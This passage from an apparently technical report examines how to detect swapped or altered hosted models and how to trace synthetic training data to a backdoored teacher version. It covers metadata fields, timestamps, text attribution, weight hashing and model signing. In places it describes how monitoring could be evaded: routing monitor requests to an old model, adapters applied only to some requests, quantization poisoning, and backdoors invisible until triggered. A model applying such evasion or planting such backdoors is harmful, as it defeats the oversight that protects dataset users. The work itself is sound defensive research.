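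The paper's own method requires the weights of the model that the host claims to serve. For each response, the tester runs that model and measures how surprising every token is, compared with how surprising the model's own tokens would be on average:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative log probability of token $t$, $H_t$ is its expected value, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. An unusual temperature or penalty shifts the scores of all responses together, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. The tester then counts the individual responses that score above 3. Too many suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

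With 200 requests under ordinary user settings, this method caught every case in which Gemma-4-26B-A4B replaced 10% of the answers from Gemma-4-31B. It caught 69% of cases in which Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host replaced 10% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B, but none when Qwen3.6-27B came from its developer's own platform. Detection can therefore depend on how a company serves the model. On 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, false alarms stayed below 7%.

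### What the tests can't detect

An alarm shows that outputs have changed, but not why. New weights, a different system prompt, numerical rounding and a different type of chip can all shift the log probabilities of "x". Chauvin and colleagues accept this because any of these changes can affect an application, and they propose using the cheap test to decide when a more thorough investigation is worthwhile. Someone looking for a compromised teacher model can therefore expect most alarms to have harmless causes.

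The most worrying gap is in detecting LoRA adapters, where all the methods did worse than on ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and LoRA took 256 steps to cover the same distance. LoRA can change the weights only in a limited number of directions, so each step makes only part of the change that ordinary training would. The experiment used the same very small learning rate for both, but developers often train adapters with much larger steps, which should make the changes easier to detect.

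A provider can also apply an adapter only to certain requests. For example, a monitor that sends the letter "x" would probably never have triggered the hidden safeguards that Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5. Similarly, a change that shortens answers may leave the first token unchanged.

Providers are also restricting the access these tests need. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which made single-token requests through OpenRouter impossible. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log probabilities, so log probability tracking can't be used on it. OpenAI says the model also doesn't accept a custom temperature or let users turn off reasoning. B3IT needs a very low temperature and access to the first token the model writes, so its present form doesn't suit Astra. Testers can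 still compare finished answers, but they also have to pay for the reasoning behind each one.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring requests and send them to the old model. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to a provider's reputation would outweigh the benefit of hiding a change. That seems right for large companies but less so for an anonymous reseller. Contracts can also discourage monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may deter outside evaluation.

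Every comparison over time needs samples from before the change. Collecting them for B3IT cost less than half a cent per endpoint, but this has to happen while the old version is still in service. With an open-weight model, someone who starts late can download the old weights and generate new reference answers, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama. If a closed model changed in March and nobody had saved suitable responses by then, a monitor that starts in April has no earlier responses to compare with.

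## With today's records, which data can be traced to a compromised version?

When an old version of a closed model is no longer available, an investigator can use only what the dataset's producer saved while that version was in service: the metadata returned with each response, the dates of generation, and the text of the dataset. How much of the dataset must be discarded depends mostly on which of these the producer kept.

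### The name in the response

A response usually includes a model name. If the producer requested an alias, that name may be more exact than the alias, depending on the service.

| Where the request went | Name in the request | Name in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | "gemini-flash-latest" | A specific model |
| Google's Vertex AI | "gemini-flash-latest" | "gemini-flash-latest" |
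| OpenRouter | "~anthropic/claude-opus-latest" | A specific model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Microsoft's Azure, Completions API | "gpt-5-01", a customer's own label | "gpt-5-2025-08-07" |
| Microsoft's Azure, Responses API | "gpt-5-01", a customer's own label | "gpt-5-01" |

The two Google rows come from users' reports. In the Google developer forum thread *Inconsistent Model Name*, Ravi_Sharma87 asked why requests for "gemini-flash-latest" appeared on the usage dashboard as "gemini-2.5-flash". A reply explained that Google bills for the specific model and that the response metadata also names it. An old bill could therefore help identify a teacher model whose name the producer did not save.

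The thread *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI* reports that the field that should hold the model version only repeated the alias, and that a separate request for information about the model returned the version "default". The developer who started the thread sent seven prompts at temperature zero to identify the model. Five answers matched those of Gemini 2.5 Flash exactly, and four matched those of a Gemini 3 Flash preview. The test doesn't show that the alias led to a third model, as the developer concluded, because identical requests often get different answers at temperature zero and the developer didn't report how often the alias matched itself. With five matches out of seven, the alias could easily have led to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

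Azure customers create a "deployment" of a model and choose its name. Zairi (2026), in *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name*, complained that the newer of two APIs returned only that name. A Microsoft moderator replied that this was by design, because a customer can then upgrade a deployment to a newer model without changing any application, and advised customers to record the model and version when they create the deployment. A producer who didn't do that and later upgraded would have the same label on data from two models.

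Even a service that resolves aliases can return a name whose underlying model may still change. OpenRouter says that its "latest" names never resolve to another alias. But it lists "openai/gpt-chat-latest" as an ordinary model, and OpenRouter's *GPT Chat Latest* (2026) explains that this name points to OpenAI's own alias, "chat-latest". OpenAI's *chat-latest* lists no more specific snapshot, only "chat-latest" itself.

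OpenRouter's "latest" names can also make the saved settings wrong. If such a name starts pointing to a model that requires reasoning, OpenRouter changes a request for no reasoning into one for the lowest amount the new model supports. The producer's log would still list reasoning as off.

A specific model name may still cover several versions. On May 29, 2026, a developer sent 25 requests to "gemini-3.5-flash", and 17 of them failed with a message that Google couldn't find a model called "gemini-v4p1s-rev24-ajax-sentinel". The other eight got normal answers. The developer's report, *gemini-3.5-flash alias intermittently returns 404* (2026), infers that Google was spreading requests for one public name over several internal builds. That is plausible, but the missing build may never have answered a request, and two builds could have the same weights and differ only in the software around them.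 Google evidently uses finer labels internally than the ones it returns to customers.

The data producer's software can also fail to record the model version. In April 2026, nadja-y (2026) reported in *fix(core): record response's modelVersion in session transcript* that Google's command-line tool for Gemini saved the model name it had resolved before sending the request and ignored the version in the response. Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, fills in "unknown-model-version" if the server sends no version. A dataset with that value in every row would appear to have complete records.

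When the field works, it can quickly show which version answered. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user suspected that Google had stopped redirecting its March 2025 preview, partly because the answers looked like the old model's. The field in the response read "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25", the experimental version, which Google hadn't redirected.

### What system_fingerprint identifies

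OpenAI once offered something closer to a version label for the whole system. In November 2023 it added a setting that fixes the random seed and began to return a "system_fingerprint" field. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defines the fingerprint as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. Two requests with the same seed, settings and fingerprint should get mostly identical answers. OpenAI expected to change the numerical configuration a few times a year.

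The definition suggests that one model should have one fingerprint at a time. A user tested this in spring 2024 and published the results on OpenAI's forum as *AI model fingerprints are not unique*. In 100 requests, "gpt-4-turbo" returned four different fingerprints, which appeared 54, 32, 10 and 4 times. Fixing the seed made no difference. By April 29, all five models the user tested had only new fingerprints, although all five names included a date.

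The definition implies that one model can have several fingerprints if OpenAI runs the same weights on servers with different configurations. The user guessed that different generations of Nvidia chips might be responsible, but OpenAI hadn't said. Whatever the cause, a new fingerprint is weak evidence of new weights. In the user's shorter tests, the alias "gpt-4-turbo" also shared fingerprints with the snapshot it stood for, which is reassuring because both names should lead to the same servers.

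A matching fingerprint also does not guarantee matching text. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns that answers often vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. In its example with a fixed seed, two of three stories about the beginning of the universe are identical and the third soon diverges.

The fingerprint could still have helped with tracing, though OpenAI didn't advertise that use. Suppose a producer saved it with every row, and the fingerprints changed from one group to another partway through a day when OpenAI moved an alias. The producer could then split that day's rows at the right point without knowing the hour of the change. OpenAI could also name the fingerprints of a compromised version, and anyone who had saved fingerprints could search for them.

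Few producers will be able to do this with new data. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference for the older Chat Completions API, still lists the fingerprint field but now marks it as deprecated. The newer Responses API doesn't have the field, judging by the full list in OpenAI's *Cancel a response*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol work with both APIs but can call tools only through the newer one, so data from agents will usually lack a fingerprint.

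Even before that, system fingerprints were not always available. The thread *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613* records that older GPT-4 models never returned one, and that some models that should have returned one gave an empty value for a time. *Empty Responses from GPT Reasoning Models* reproduces a February 2026 response from "gpt-5-2025-08-07" in which the field is also empty.

### Request identifiers and times

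Every OpenAI response comes with a request ID. OpenAI's *API Overview* advises customers to log it so that the support team can investigate problems. Customers can also attach their own ID of up to 512 characters, which OpenAI stores and can later use to check whether and when it received a request.

An outsider can't determine the model version from such an identifier, but the provider might be able to if it still has the matching log. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, unless the law or another exception requires longer. Other internal records may last longer, but a producer can't count on them. If someone discovers a fault three months after generation, the provider may no longer be able to match the identifiers to a model version.

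Timestamps don't expire in this way, so a producer only has to keep the field. OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses APIs both return the time a response was created, to the second, and the Responses API also returns the time it was completed. Google returns the time the request reached its server, in a format that allows nanosecond precision. All of these times are far more precise than any public record of when a model changed.

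### What dataset cards record

A dataset card, the page that describes a dataset on a site such as Hugging Face, is often the only lineage record that people who train on the data see. Six well-known collections show how much these records differ. Alpaca, from Stanford, is an early set of 52,000 instructions with answers. OpenHermes 2.5 merges many older collections. Cosmopedia, from Hugging Face, consists of synthetic textbooks, stories and articles. WildChat-1M holds real users' conversations with OpenAI's models. OpenMathReasoning and Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1, both from Nvidia, contain worked solutions and other training examples.

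| Dataset | How it names the teacher | Kind of name | Time on each row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | "text-davinci-003" | Numbered version of a closed model | No |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (2023) | Mostly GPT-4, through the names of the merged collections | Family | No |
| Cosmopedia (2024) | "Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1" | Open-weight release | No |
| WildChat-1M (2024) | Names such as "gpt-4-0314", on each conversation | Dated snapshot | Yes |
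| OpenMathReasoning (2025) | "DeepSeek-R1" or "QwQ-32B", on each solution | Open-weight release | No |
| Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1 (2025) | "DeepSeek-R1-0528" and "Qwen3-235B-A22B" | Open-weight release, one with a date | No |

WildChat would be the easiest dataset to search after a recall. Its creators ran a chatbot and logged the conversations, so each one has a dated model name and a time. Datasets that producers generated on purpose come with less of this information. The name of an open-weight release is much more useful than "GPT-4", because anyone can download the model and test it, but it doesn't include a commit hash for the exact revision or show whether the producer ran the weights or bought the answers from a host.

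A dataset's publication date can partly replace a missing generation date. Nvidia released OpenMathReasoning in April 2025, before DeepSeek published the R1-0528 update at the end of May, so "DeepSeek-R1" in that dataset must refer to the January release. The same label on a dataset published in August 2025 could refer to either version.

Because OpenHermes merges other collections, anyone who learned that one GPT-4 snapshot was compromised would have to check each original collection for better notes, which may not exist. Newer records aren't always more exact. The labels in STILTS-NLI (2026), for example, are vague.

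### Recalling a million rows

OpenAI's changelog gives the dates when "chat-latest" moved to a new model, which can be used to calculate how much a better record saves. The compromise below is invented, but the dates are real.

A producer uses "chat-latest" to generate a million rows from September 1 to November 30, 2026, at an even rate of about 10,989 rows a day for 91 days. OpenAI moved the alias on October 7 and again on November 24. Suppose the snapshot served between those two moves turns out to have a backdoor. It was in service for 48 full or nearly full days, 25 in October and 23 in November.

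| What the producer saved | Period to remove | Rows removed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day of each request | October 7 to November 23 | About 527,000 | 53% |
| The same, with a margin of one day at each end | October 6 to November 24 | About 549,000 | 55% |
| The month of each request | October and November | About 670,000 | 67% |
| Only the alias | Everything | 1,000,000 | 100% |

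The producer loses about 143,000 sound rows, from the first six days of October and the last seven of November, if it recorded only the month, and about 473,000 if it recorded only the alias. Recording a date for each row would have prevented either loss.

The smallest cut could leave backdoored rows in the dataset, because OpenAI gives the day of each change but not the hour. If it moved the alias at noon on November 24, the backdoored snapshot generated about 5,500 rows that morning, which a cut ending on November 23 would miss. The margin of a day removes them but also discards up to 22,000 sound rows, which seems acceptable to avoid a backdoor.

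Even with the margin, time zones can cause a producer to miss some of the data. If OpenAI dates its changelog by San Francisco time and moved the alias at 6 p.m. on November 24, the switch happened at 2 a.m. on November 25 in UTC, which most software uses to store times. A producer who removes everything dated November 24 or earlier in UTC would miss the last two hours before the switch. A gradual rollout would make the boundary even less clear, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Extending the cutoff by another day would remove 11,000 more rows.

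A producer who didn't record when each row was generated might be able to reconstruct the approximate dates. OpenAI's usage dashboard can group requests by API key, so a producer who used a separate key for the dataset can see its daily request counts. If the rows are still in the order they were generated, and each request produced exactly one row, these counts show roughly where each day begins in the file. Shuffling the rows, a routine step before training, destroys this evidence unless an unshuffled copy survives.

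The result also depends on the rows being generated at an even rate. Many producers generate a dataset in a single run of a few days. If this producer had made all its rows in the third week of September, a record of the month alone would have cleared the whole dataset. If it had made them in the third week of October, even exact timestamps would not have cleared any rows. Exact dates help most when generation is slow or resumes after a break.

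### When a fallback model wrote the bad rows

All these figures assume that "chat-latest" wrote every row. Suppose instead that the producer requested a different model, and the producer's own software switched to "chat-latest" when that model refused or was overloaded. If this happened for 4% of the rows, spread evenly over the three months, the backdoored snapshot wrote only about 21,000 rows. Those rows are scattered over the same 48 days, so a producer selecting by date would still discard all 527,000 rows, including 24 sound rows for every bad one.

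A compromised fallback model that stayed the same throughout would be worse. Its 40,000 rows would be spread across all 91 days, so dates couldn't rule out any of the million rows. The dataset's label wouldn't mention the compromised model, so the producer might never learn that a recall applied to this data.

If each row recorded the name of the model that answered, the same search would find exactly the 40,000. Claude's API returns that name, but the producer has to save it at the time. In the default mode, Anthropic chooses the fallback model by the type of refusal, and its Models API doesn't list those choices. So someone who saved only "claude-fable-5" can't look up afterwards which model would have answered a given prompt.

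### Does the text reveal its author?

If the metadata is gone, the text might still show which model generated it. Studies have reported high scores for this kind of identification, but most are for an easier task than a recall would require.

LLMmap (Pasquini et al., 2025) identifies a live model by sending it a few carefully chosen questions, turning the answers into a numerical signature, and comparing that with the signatures of known models. With eight questions, it told 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. This is encouraging because it distinguishes versions and not just families. But the method needs answers to its own questions, and a finished dataset contains only answers to the producer's questions. LLMmap is therefore more useful for checking a teacher during generation than for tracing its data later.

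Tracing a dataset to a model requires a method that works on the text the dataset already contains. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified which model wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The five models came from different companies, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier could tell two versions of ChatGPT apart.

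*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether methods trained on one version of a model family can recognize text from later versions. The study collected texts of 90 to 220 words from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Several methods were trained on the oldest version in each family and tested on the other three. The paper's own method, ATLAS, makes small additions to an existing language model, with a separate set trained to predict each family's text. It then attributes a text to the family whose set best predicts it, token by token.

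ATLAS limits how much any single token can affect a family's score. Suppose the set for the Claude family gives the next token a probability of 0.2 and the set for the GPT family gives it 0.1. GPT scores 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 on that token. Claude's ratio would be 0.2/0.1 = 2, but ATLAS caps it at 1. A family can therefore lose at most one point on a single very unlikely token, and the decision depends on the average over the whole text.

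| Test | ATLAS | The classifier from *Idiosyncrasies* |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of text as in training | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New versions and new kinds of text | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The fall from the first row to the second shows that versions of one family write differently, which is promising for tracing. But both methods were used to identify which *family* wrote a text. Ko and colleagues count every GPT model as the same author, and they designed ATLAS to keep working when a new version arrives. A recall needs a method that detects the differences between versions that ATLAS is meant to ignore.

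Family attribution can help detect fallback between companies. Suppose a Claude model wrote 4% of a million rows labelled as GPT. A classifier that is right 99.7% of the time for both families would find nearly all of those 40,000 rows and wrongly flag about 2,900 others. If the classifier wasn't trained on these versions and is right only 84.3% of the time, it would miss about 6,300 of the Claude rows and wrongly flag about 150,000 others. The higher accuracy therefore applies to a real dataset only if the classifier was trained on the versions that wrote it.

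### Two versions of one model

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, come closer to the question of a recall. They sent 799 open-ended prompts to 19 models and trained simple classifiers on features of the answers, including length, layout, grammar, word choice and meaning. Choosing among eight models, each from a different family, the classifier identified the right one 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 67.0% when formatting, punctuation, capitals and the beginnings and ends of the answers were removed, and to 55.9% when another model had also paraphrased the text. Producers often clean or rewrite synthetic text before training, so the lower figures may be more realistic.

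They then asked classifiers to choose between two related models, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair | Relationship | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Same generation, different size | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Same size, later version | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Later generation | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 74.6% |
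| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% |

The second row is the best available stand-in for two snapshots of one model. A classifier can tell the two versions apart, but not well enough to sort individual dataset rows. If the producer with only the alias "chat-latest" filtered its dataset with a classifier that was right 66.4% of the time, it would keep about 177,000 backdoored rows and discard about 159,000 sound ones. Successive snapshots of "chat-latest" may be easier or harder to separate than these Llama models. The teacher-student pairs suggest that the difficulty varies a lot, since one student was almost impossible to confuse with its teacher and another was often mistaken for its teacher.

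Accuracy improves when both models' answers to the same prompt are available. Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average of the candidates' answers to each prompt, which removes the prompt's contribution. For Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B, this raised accuracy to 73.3%. An investigator could do this only if both versions were still in service or their answers to the same prompts had been saved.

### Judging many rows together

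Groups of rows are much easier to attribute than single rows. If a classifier is right 66.4% of the time on each row, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 rows from the same version is right about 96% of the time, and a vote over 101 rows is right more than 99.9% of the time. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes groups of samples. It uses a statistical test of whether most of a set came from a particular model, allowing for some samples from elsewhere. Its examples are sets of code that may have come from DeepSeek-Coder or CodeGemma.

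Voting works only if the investigator already knows which rows belong together. Dates provide such groups, so text is most useful when the metadata is nearly good enough to identify the version by itself. In the "chat-latest" example, the producer knows that the rows from mid-September came from the old snapshot and those from late October came from the backdoored one. A classifier trained on those rows can judge the rows from each hour of October 7 as a group. At an even rate there are about 458 rows an hour, so the vote should locate the change to within an hour or so, as long as the prompts didn't also change that day. The same procedure could divide the rows from November 24.

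A producer who kept only the alias and shuffled the rows can't do this, because they have no groups of rows to vote on and no rows of known version to learn from. Fallback causes the same problem because it mixes individual rows from the compromised version in with the good ones.

A backdoor may not affect a snapshot's text until the trigger appears, so a classifier has to rely on other differences between the compromised snapshot and its predecessor. Such differences usually exist, since a new snapshot typically includes many changes. If an attacker added only the backdoor, even large groups of texts might contain too little evidence to tell the two versions apart.

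### After retirement

Most of these methods need examples known to have come from the suspect version. Anyone can generate more while the version is in service, but not after it is retired, and closed models don't stay in service long. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only two weeks. Safety or legal problems can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI might have to withdraw a compromised model quickly, so investigators could lose access to it just as they learn they need it.

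The snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07" will shut down on December 11, 2026, and after that the only text available from it will be what people have saved. Until then, a producer who used it as a teacher can send it a few hundred of the dataset's prompts and store the answers. Those answers would provide labelled text for training a classifier and for comparing with other rows of uncertain origin.

Once a model is retired, nobody outside the company can collect new samples of its writing, put LLMmap's questions to it, try a suspected trigger, or check whether a student model's strange trait was already present in its teacher. Outsiders also can't measure how much its answers to the same question vary, so a difference between two sets of saved answers becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but doesn't promise it. That could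 help a large company, but it would be expensive for someone who only wants to check a public dataset.

The notice periods apply to names, so a snapshot behind an alias can disappear without notice. When OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" to a new snapshot on November 24, the name kept working, so OpenAI had no name to deprecate. The previous snapshot, in place since October 7, had no public name, and customers lost access to it the day the new one was announced. Someone who had saved log probabilities with the answers would still have a detailed trace of it. OpenRouter listed log probabilities among the alias's options in May 2026, but they make the stored data much larger, and few producers would have had a reason to request them.

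## What identifier would pin a teacher version exactly?

A public name for the October snapshot of "chat-latest" would have helped investigators, but OpenAI would still have controlled which model it referred to. Software archivists solved the same problem earlier by computing each identifier from the object itself.

### Assigned names and computed identifiers

A registry stores where an article's DOI (digital object identifier) leads, and someone can change that entry while the DOI stays the same. Di Cosmo, Gruenpeter and Zacchiroli (2020), in *Referencing Source Code Artifacts*, examined several such systems and found no widely used one with a reliable technical way to check that an object matches its label. For source code, they wanted identifiers that depend on no middleman "that could silently change the association between identifiers and referenced objects". A model provider makes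 this kind of change when it points an existing model name to a different version.

Their alternative is to hash the object and use the result as its identifier:

$$\text{id}(x) = H(x)$$

If somebody swaps $x$ for a different object $x'$, anyone who has the identifier can hash $x'$ and see that it doesn't match. The identifier would match both objects only if they had the same hash, and nobody has found two different objects with the same SHA-256 hash. A provider could still publish a hash that doesn't belong to the model it runs.

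Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, uses this method on a large scale. By December 2025 it held more than 27 billion unique files, according to *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026). Its identifiers, called SWHIDs, became an international standard in April 2025. For example, "swh:1:cnt:94a9ed024d3859793618152ea559a168bbcbb5e2" identifies a file with the text of the GPL3 software licence, and anyone with a copy of that file can compute the same string without asking the archive. For a folder, the software hashes a list of the names and hashes of everything inside, so one string covers the whole folder. SWHIDs use an older hash function, SHA-1. Researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so SHA-256 is the better choice for models.

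Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, apply the same distinction to hosted AI. They write $r(i; c)$ for the configuration that an identifier $i$ leads to in a situation $c$, such as a particular day, region or type of account. The identifier is stable over a set of situations $C$ if

$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

where $s$ is one fixed configuration. Without this stability, a claim about $i$ is "unbound". It may be true of the system that somebody tested, but nobody can later work out which system that was. "This model name had a backdoor" is an unbound claim if the name led to three models.

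Git, the version control system that most programmers use, has labels that vary in stability. A branch name is designed to move to newer work. A tag normally marks a fixed point, such as a release, but its owner can move it. A commit hash always refers to the same commit, because Git computes it from the content. The model name "chat-latest" works like a branch, and "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" worked like a tag that Google moved to a different model version.

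The best records keep both a name and a hash, because names are easier to remember and can cover a group of versions, such as every version of Gemini 3. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes optional qualifiers that add context to a SWHID, such as the address where someone found the file. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Direct URL Data Structure* has one field for the branch, tag or commit that a user requested and a mandatory field for the exact commit. A lineage record could copy this design, with one field for the requested model name and another for the hash of the weights that generated the response.

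### Hashing the weights

Developers usually split a large model into several files, called shards, and a program can hash each one. Saving the same model with a different shard size changes every file hash, even though the weights are the same. Di Cosmo and colleagues warned more generally that hashing works well only for objects with one canonical representation. For example, an article saved as a PDF has a different hash from the same article saved as a web page.

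For a model, the canonical representation can start from the tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its layers. Files in the common safetensors format begin with a header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file. Hashing each tensor separately, and leaving out its position, removes the effect of sharding:

$$d_k = H(\text{name}_k,\ \text{format}_k,\ \text{shape}_k,\ \text{values}_k), \qquad R = H(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n)$$

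The digests $d_k$ are in alphabetical order of tensor name, and the root $R$ is a single string for all the weights. Each digest has to cover the tensor's shape because the same six numbers can form a 2-by-3 or a 3-by-2 matrix. It also has to cover the number format because the same 16 bits represent different numbers in different 16-bit formats.

*TAO* (2025), a system for checking the computations of untrusted servers, uses nearly this scheme. It sorts the tensors by name but doesn't include the name in each digest. Renaming a tensor without changing the alphabetical order would therefore leave the root the same, even though software that looks up weights by name might no longer load the model correctly. The digests do include the layout of the numbers in memory, so an identifier meant to survive re-saving would need to fix one layout for everybody.

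A small example shows why the root is more useful than the file hashes. SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, so here is a toy hash that multiplies each number by its position, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after division by 97:

$$h(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i\right) \bmod 97$$

The model has three tensors, each with two 16-bit numbers: $a = (3, 1)$, $b = (4, 1)$ and $c = (5, 9)$. With 1, 2 and 3 standing for their names, the full description of $a$ is its name, its number of bits, its length and its values, or $(1, 16, 2, 3, 1)$. Its digest is

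$$1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 16 + 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 3 + 5 \cdot 1 = 56$$

The digest of $b$ is 61. The sum for $c$ is 106, which leaves a remainder of 9. The root is $h(56, 61, 9)$, whose sum is 205, which leaves a remainder of 11.

Now save the model in two ways. Each file starts with the number of tensors in it, followed by their descriptions.

| How the model is saved | File hashes | Tensor digests | Root |
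|---|---|---|---|
| All three tensors in one file | 8 | 56, 61, 9 | 11 |
| $a$ and $b$ in one file, $c$ in another | 1 and 45 | 56, 61, 9 | 11 |

Someone comparing file hashes would conclude that these are different models. If the last weight changes from 9 to 8, the digest of $c$ becomes 4 and the root becomes 93, however the model is saved. Unrelated models would often share a root under this toy hash because it has only 97 possible values, compared with $2^{256}$ for SHA-256.

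Software can combine the tens's digests in a Merkle tree instead of hashing them as one long list. It hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root remains. Proving that a tensor belongs to a model with 300 tensors then requires about nine other digests rather than 299. Related models also share parts of the tree. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes checking the shared layers once and reusing the result for every fine-tuned variant. This saves a lot of work when a base model takes up between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte. *Sentry* (2025) speeds up the hashing by doing it on the graphics chips that run the model.

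A root identifies a model's weights as stored, not how the model behaves. Converting weights from 16 to 32 bits can preserve every value exactly, but the new number format changes the root. Different roots are therefore weak evidence that two models behave differently, although matching roots are very strong evidence that their weights are the same. Someone who searched only for a compromised teacher's root would miss every converted copy.

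### Copies, adapters and merged models

The remedy is to give each derived model its own root and a link to the roots it came from.

| Derived model | What happens to the root | What the link should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised (rounded) copy | New root | Root of the source, rounding method and software version |
| Adapter loaded next to the base model | The base model keeps its root | Roots of the base model and the adapter, and the adapter's strength |
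| Adapter added into the base weights | New root | The same |
| Merge of several models | New root | Root of every source and its share in the merge |

Someone who has the sources can often use this information to repeat the operation and compare roots. For example, adding a LoRA adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \alpha BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are the adapter's two small matrices and $\alpha$ is its strength. The roots will match only if the software rounds the numbers in the same way, so the link should include the software version.

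The links show which models to examine, but not which ones have the fault. If the source has a backdoor, its four-bit copy is suspect, although rounding may have destroyed the backdoor. The four-bit copy can also have a backdoor that the source lacks, because an attacker can design weights that behave well at full precision and badly once rounded. Sharif cites this kind of "quantization poisoning" in an Internet-Draft (a proposed technical specification) as one reason for wanting signed lineage. A warning should therefore state which root was tested.

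If nobody recorded which model a copy was made from, comparing the weights may identify it. *modelDNA* (2026) samples weights at fixed positions in each tensor and scores how similar two models are. Using 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte quantised copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1, it scored the copy at 0.998 against its full-precision source and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A test like this could have helped with the four-bit model of uncertain origin in *The Entanglement Wall*, but it might not distinguish two neighbouring revisions of the source, since both could score close to 1.

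### Commits, package URLs and signatures in 2026

Producers who use open-weight teachers can already store several computed identifiers. Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, so every saved state has a commit hash. The weights are too large for ordinary Git, so the repository contains a small text file with their SHA-256 hash. The commit hash covers that file, so it pins the weights too. But download software usually fetches the newest commit on the "main" branch unless the user specifies a revision, so a producer who leaves it out is using an alias, even with an open model.

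A commit hash is useful for fetching a model again but less useful for finding copies of it. Fixing a typo in the model's description creates a new commit with the same weights, and uploading those weights to another account creates a commit with no visible connection to the first. A tensor-level root hash would match in both cases.

A package URL, or purl, puts a name and a version into one standard line of text. The Mistral revision in *The Entanglement Wall* would be

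`pkg:huggingface/mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3@c170c708c41d`

except that a real purl would include the whole commit hash. Ecma International (2025) adopted purls as a standard in December 2025, and the Go library documented on pkg.go.dev includes the Hugging Face type. The version is optional, and without it the purl is only a name. For Conan, a package manager for C and C++, the PURL type definitions specify that leaving out the recipe revision means the latest one available. Such a purl is an alias in a standard format.

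Neither a commit hash nor a purl shows who vouches for the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) addressed this in June 2025 with a format for signing models. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that a developer lists the hash of every file, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, in a manifest and signs it with a private key. A user checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with the manifest. The recommended signing method also records each signature in a public, append-only log, as described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

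Adoption is under way but incomplete. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue. IBM and Cohere adopted the format in the months before OpenSSF's progress report *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). IBM's *Signature verification* instructions still call signing experimental and warn of breaking changes.

Model signing has three gaps as a way to trace a compromised teacher. First, the software can't yet produce a tensor-level root. Sigstore's *model_signing* mentions tensors as possible units but supports only files and pieces of files, so a re-sharded copy won't match the signed manifest.

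Second, a signature shows who approved the files, not whether the model is sound. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, described interns who sabotaged each other's training jobs by compromising a checkpoint. If someone sabotages the weights before they are signed, the signature will still be valid.

The third gap is the missing link between a copy and its source. The current format allows one statement per signature file, so a model with a long history could need tens of files. Maruseac said the planned second version would put these statements, including "model B is a quantisation of model A", in one file, with one statement per line. He also pointed out that somebody could delete a line. If the line linking B to A were missing, a recall of model A would not reach model B.

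### Why the weights are not enough

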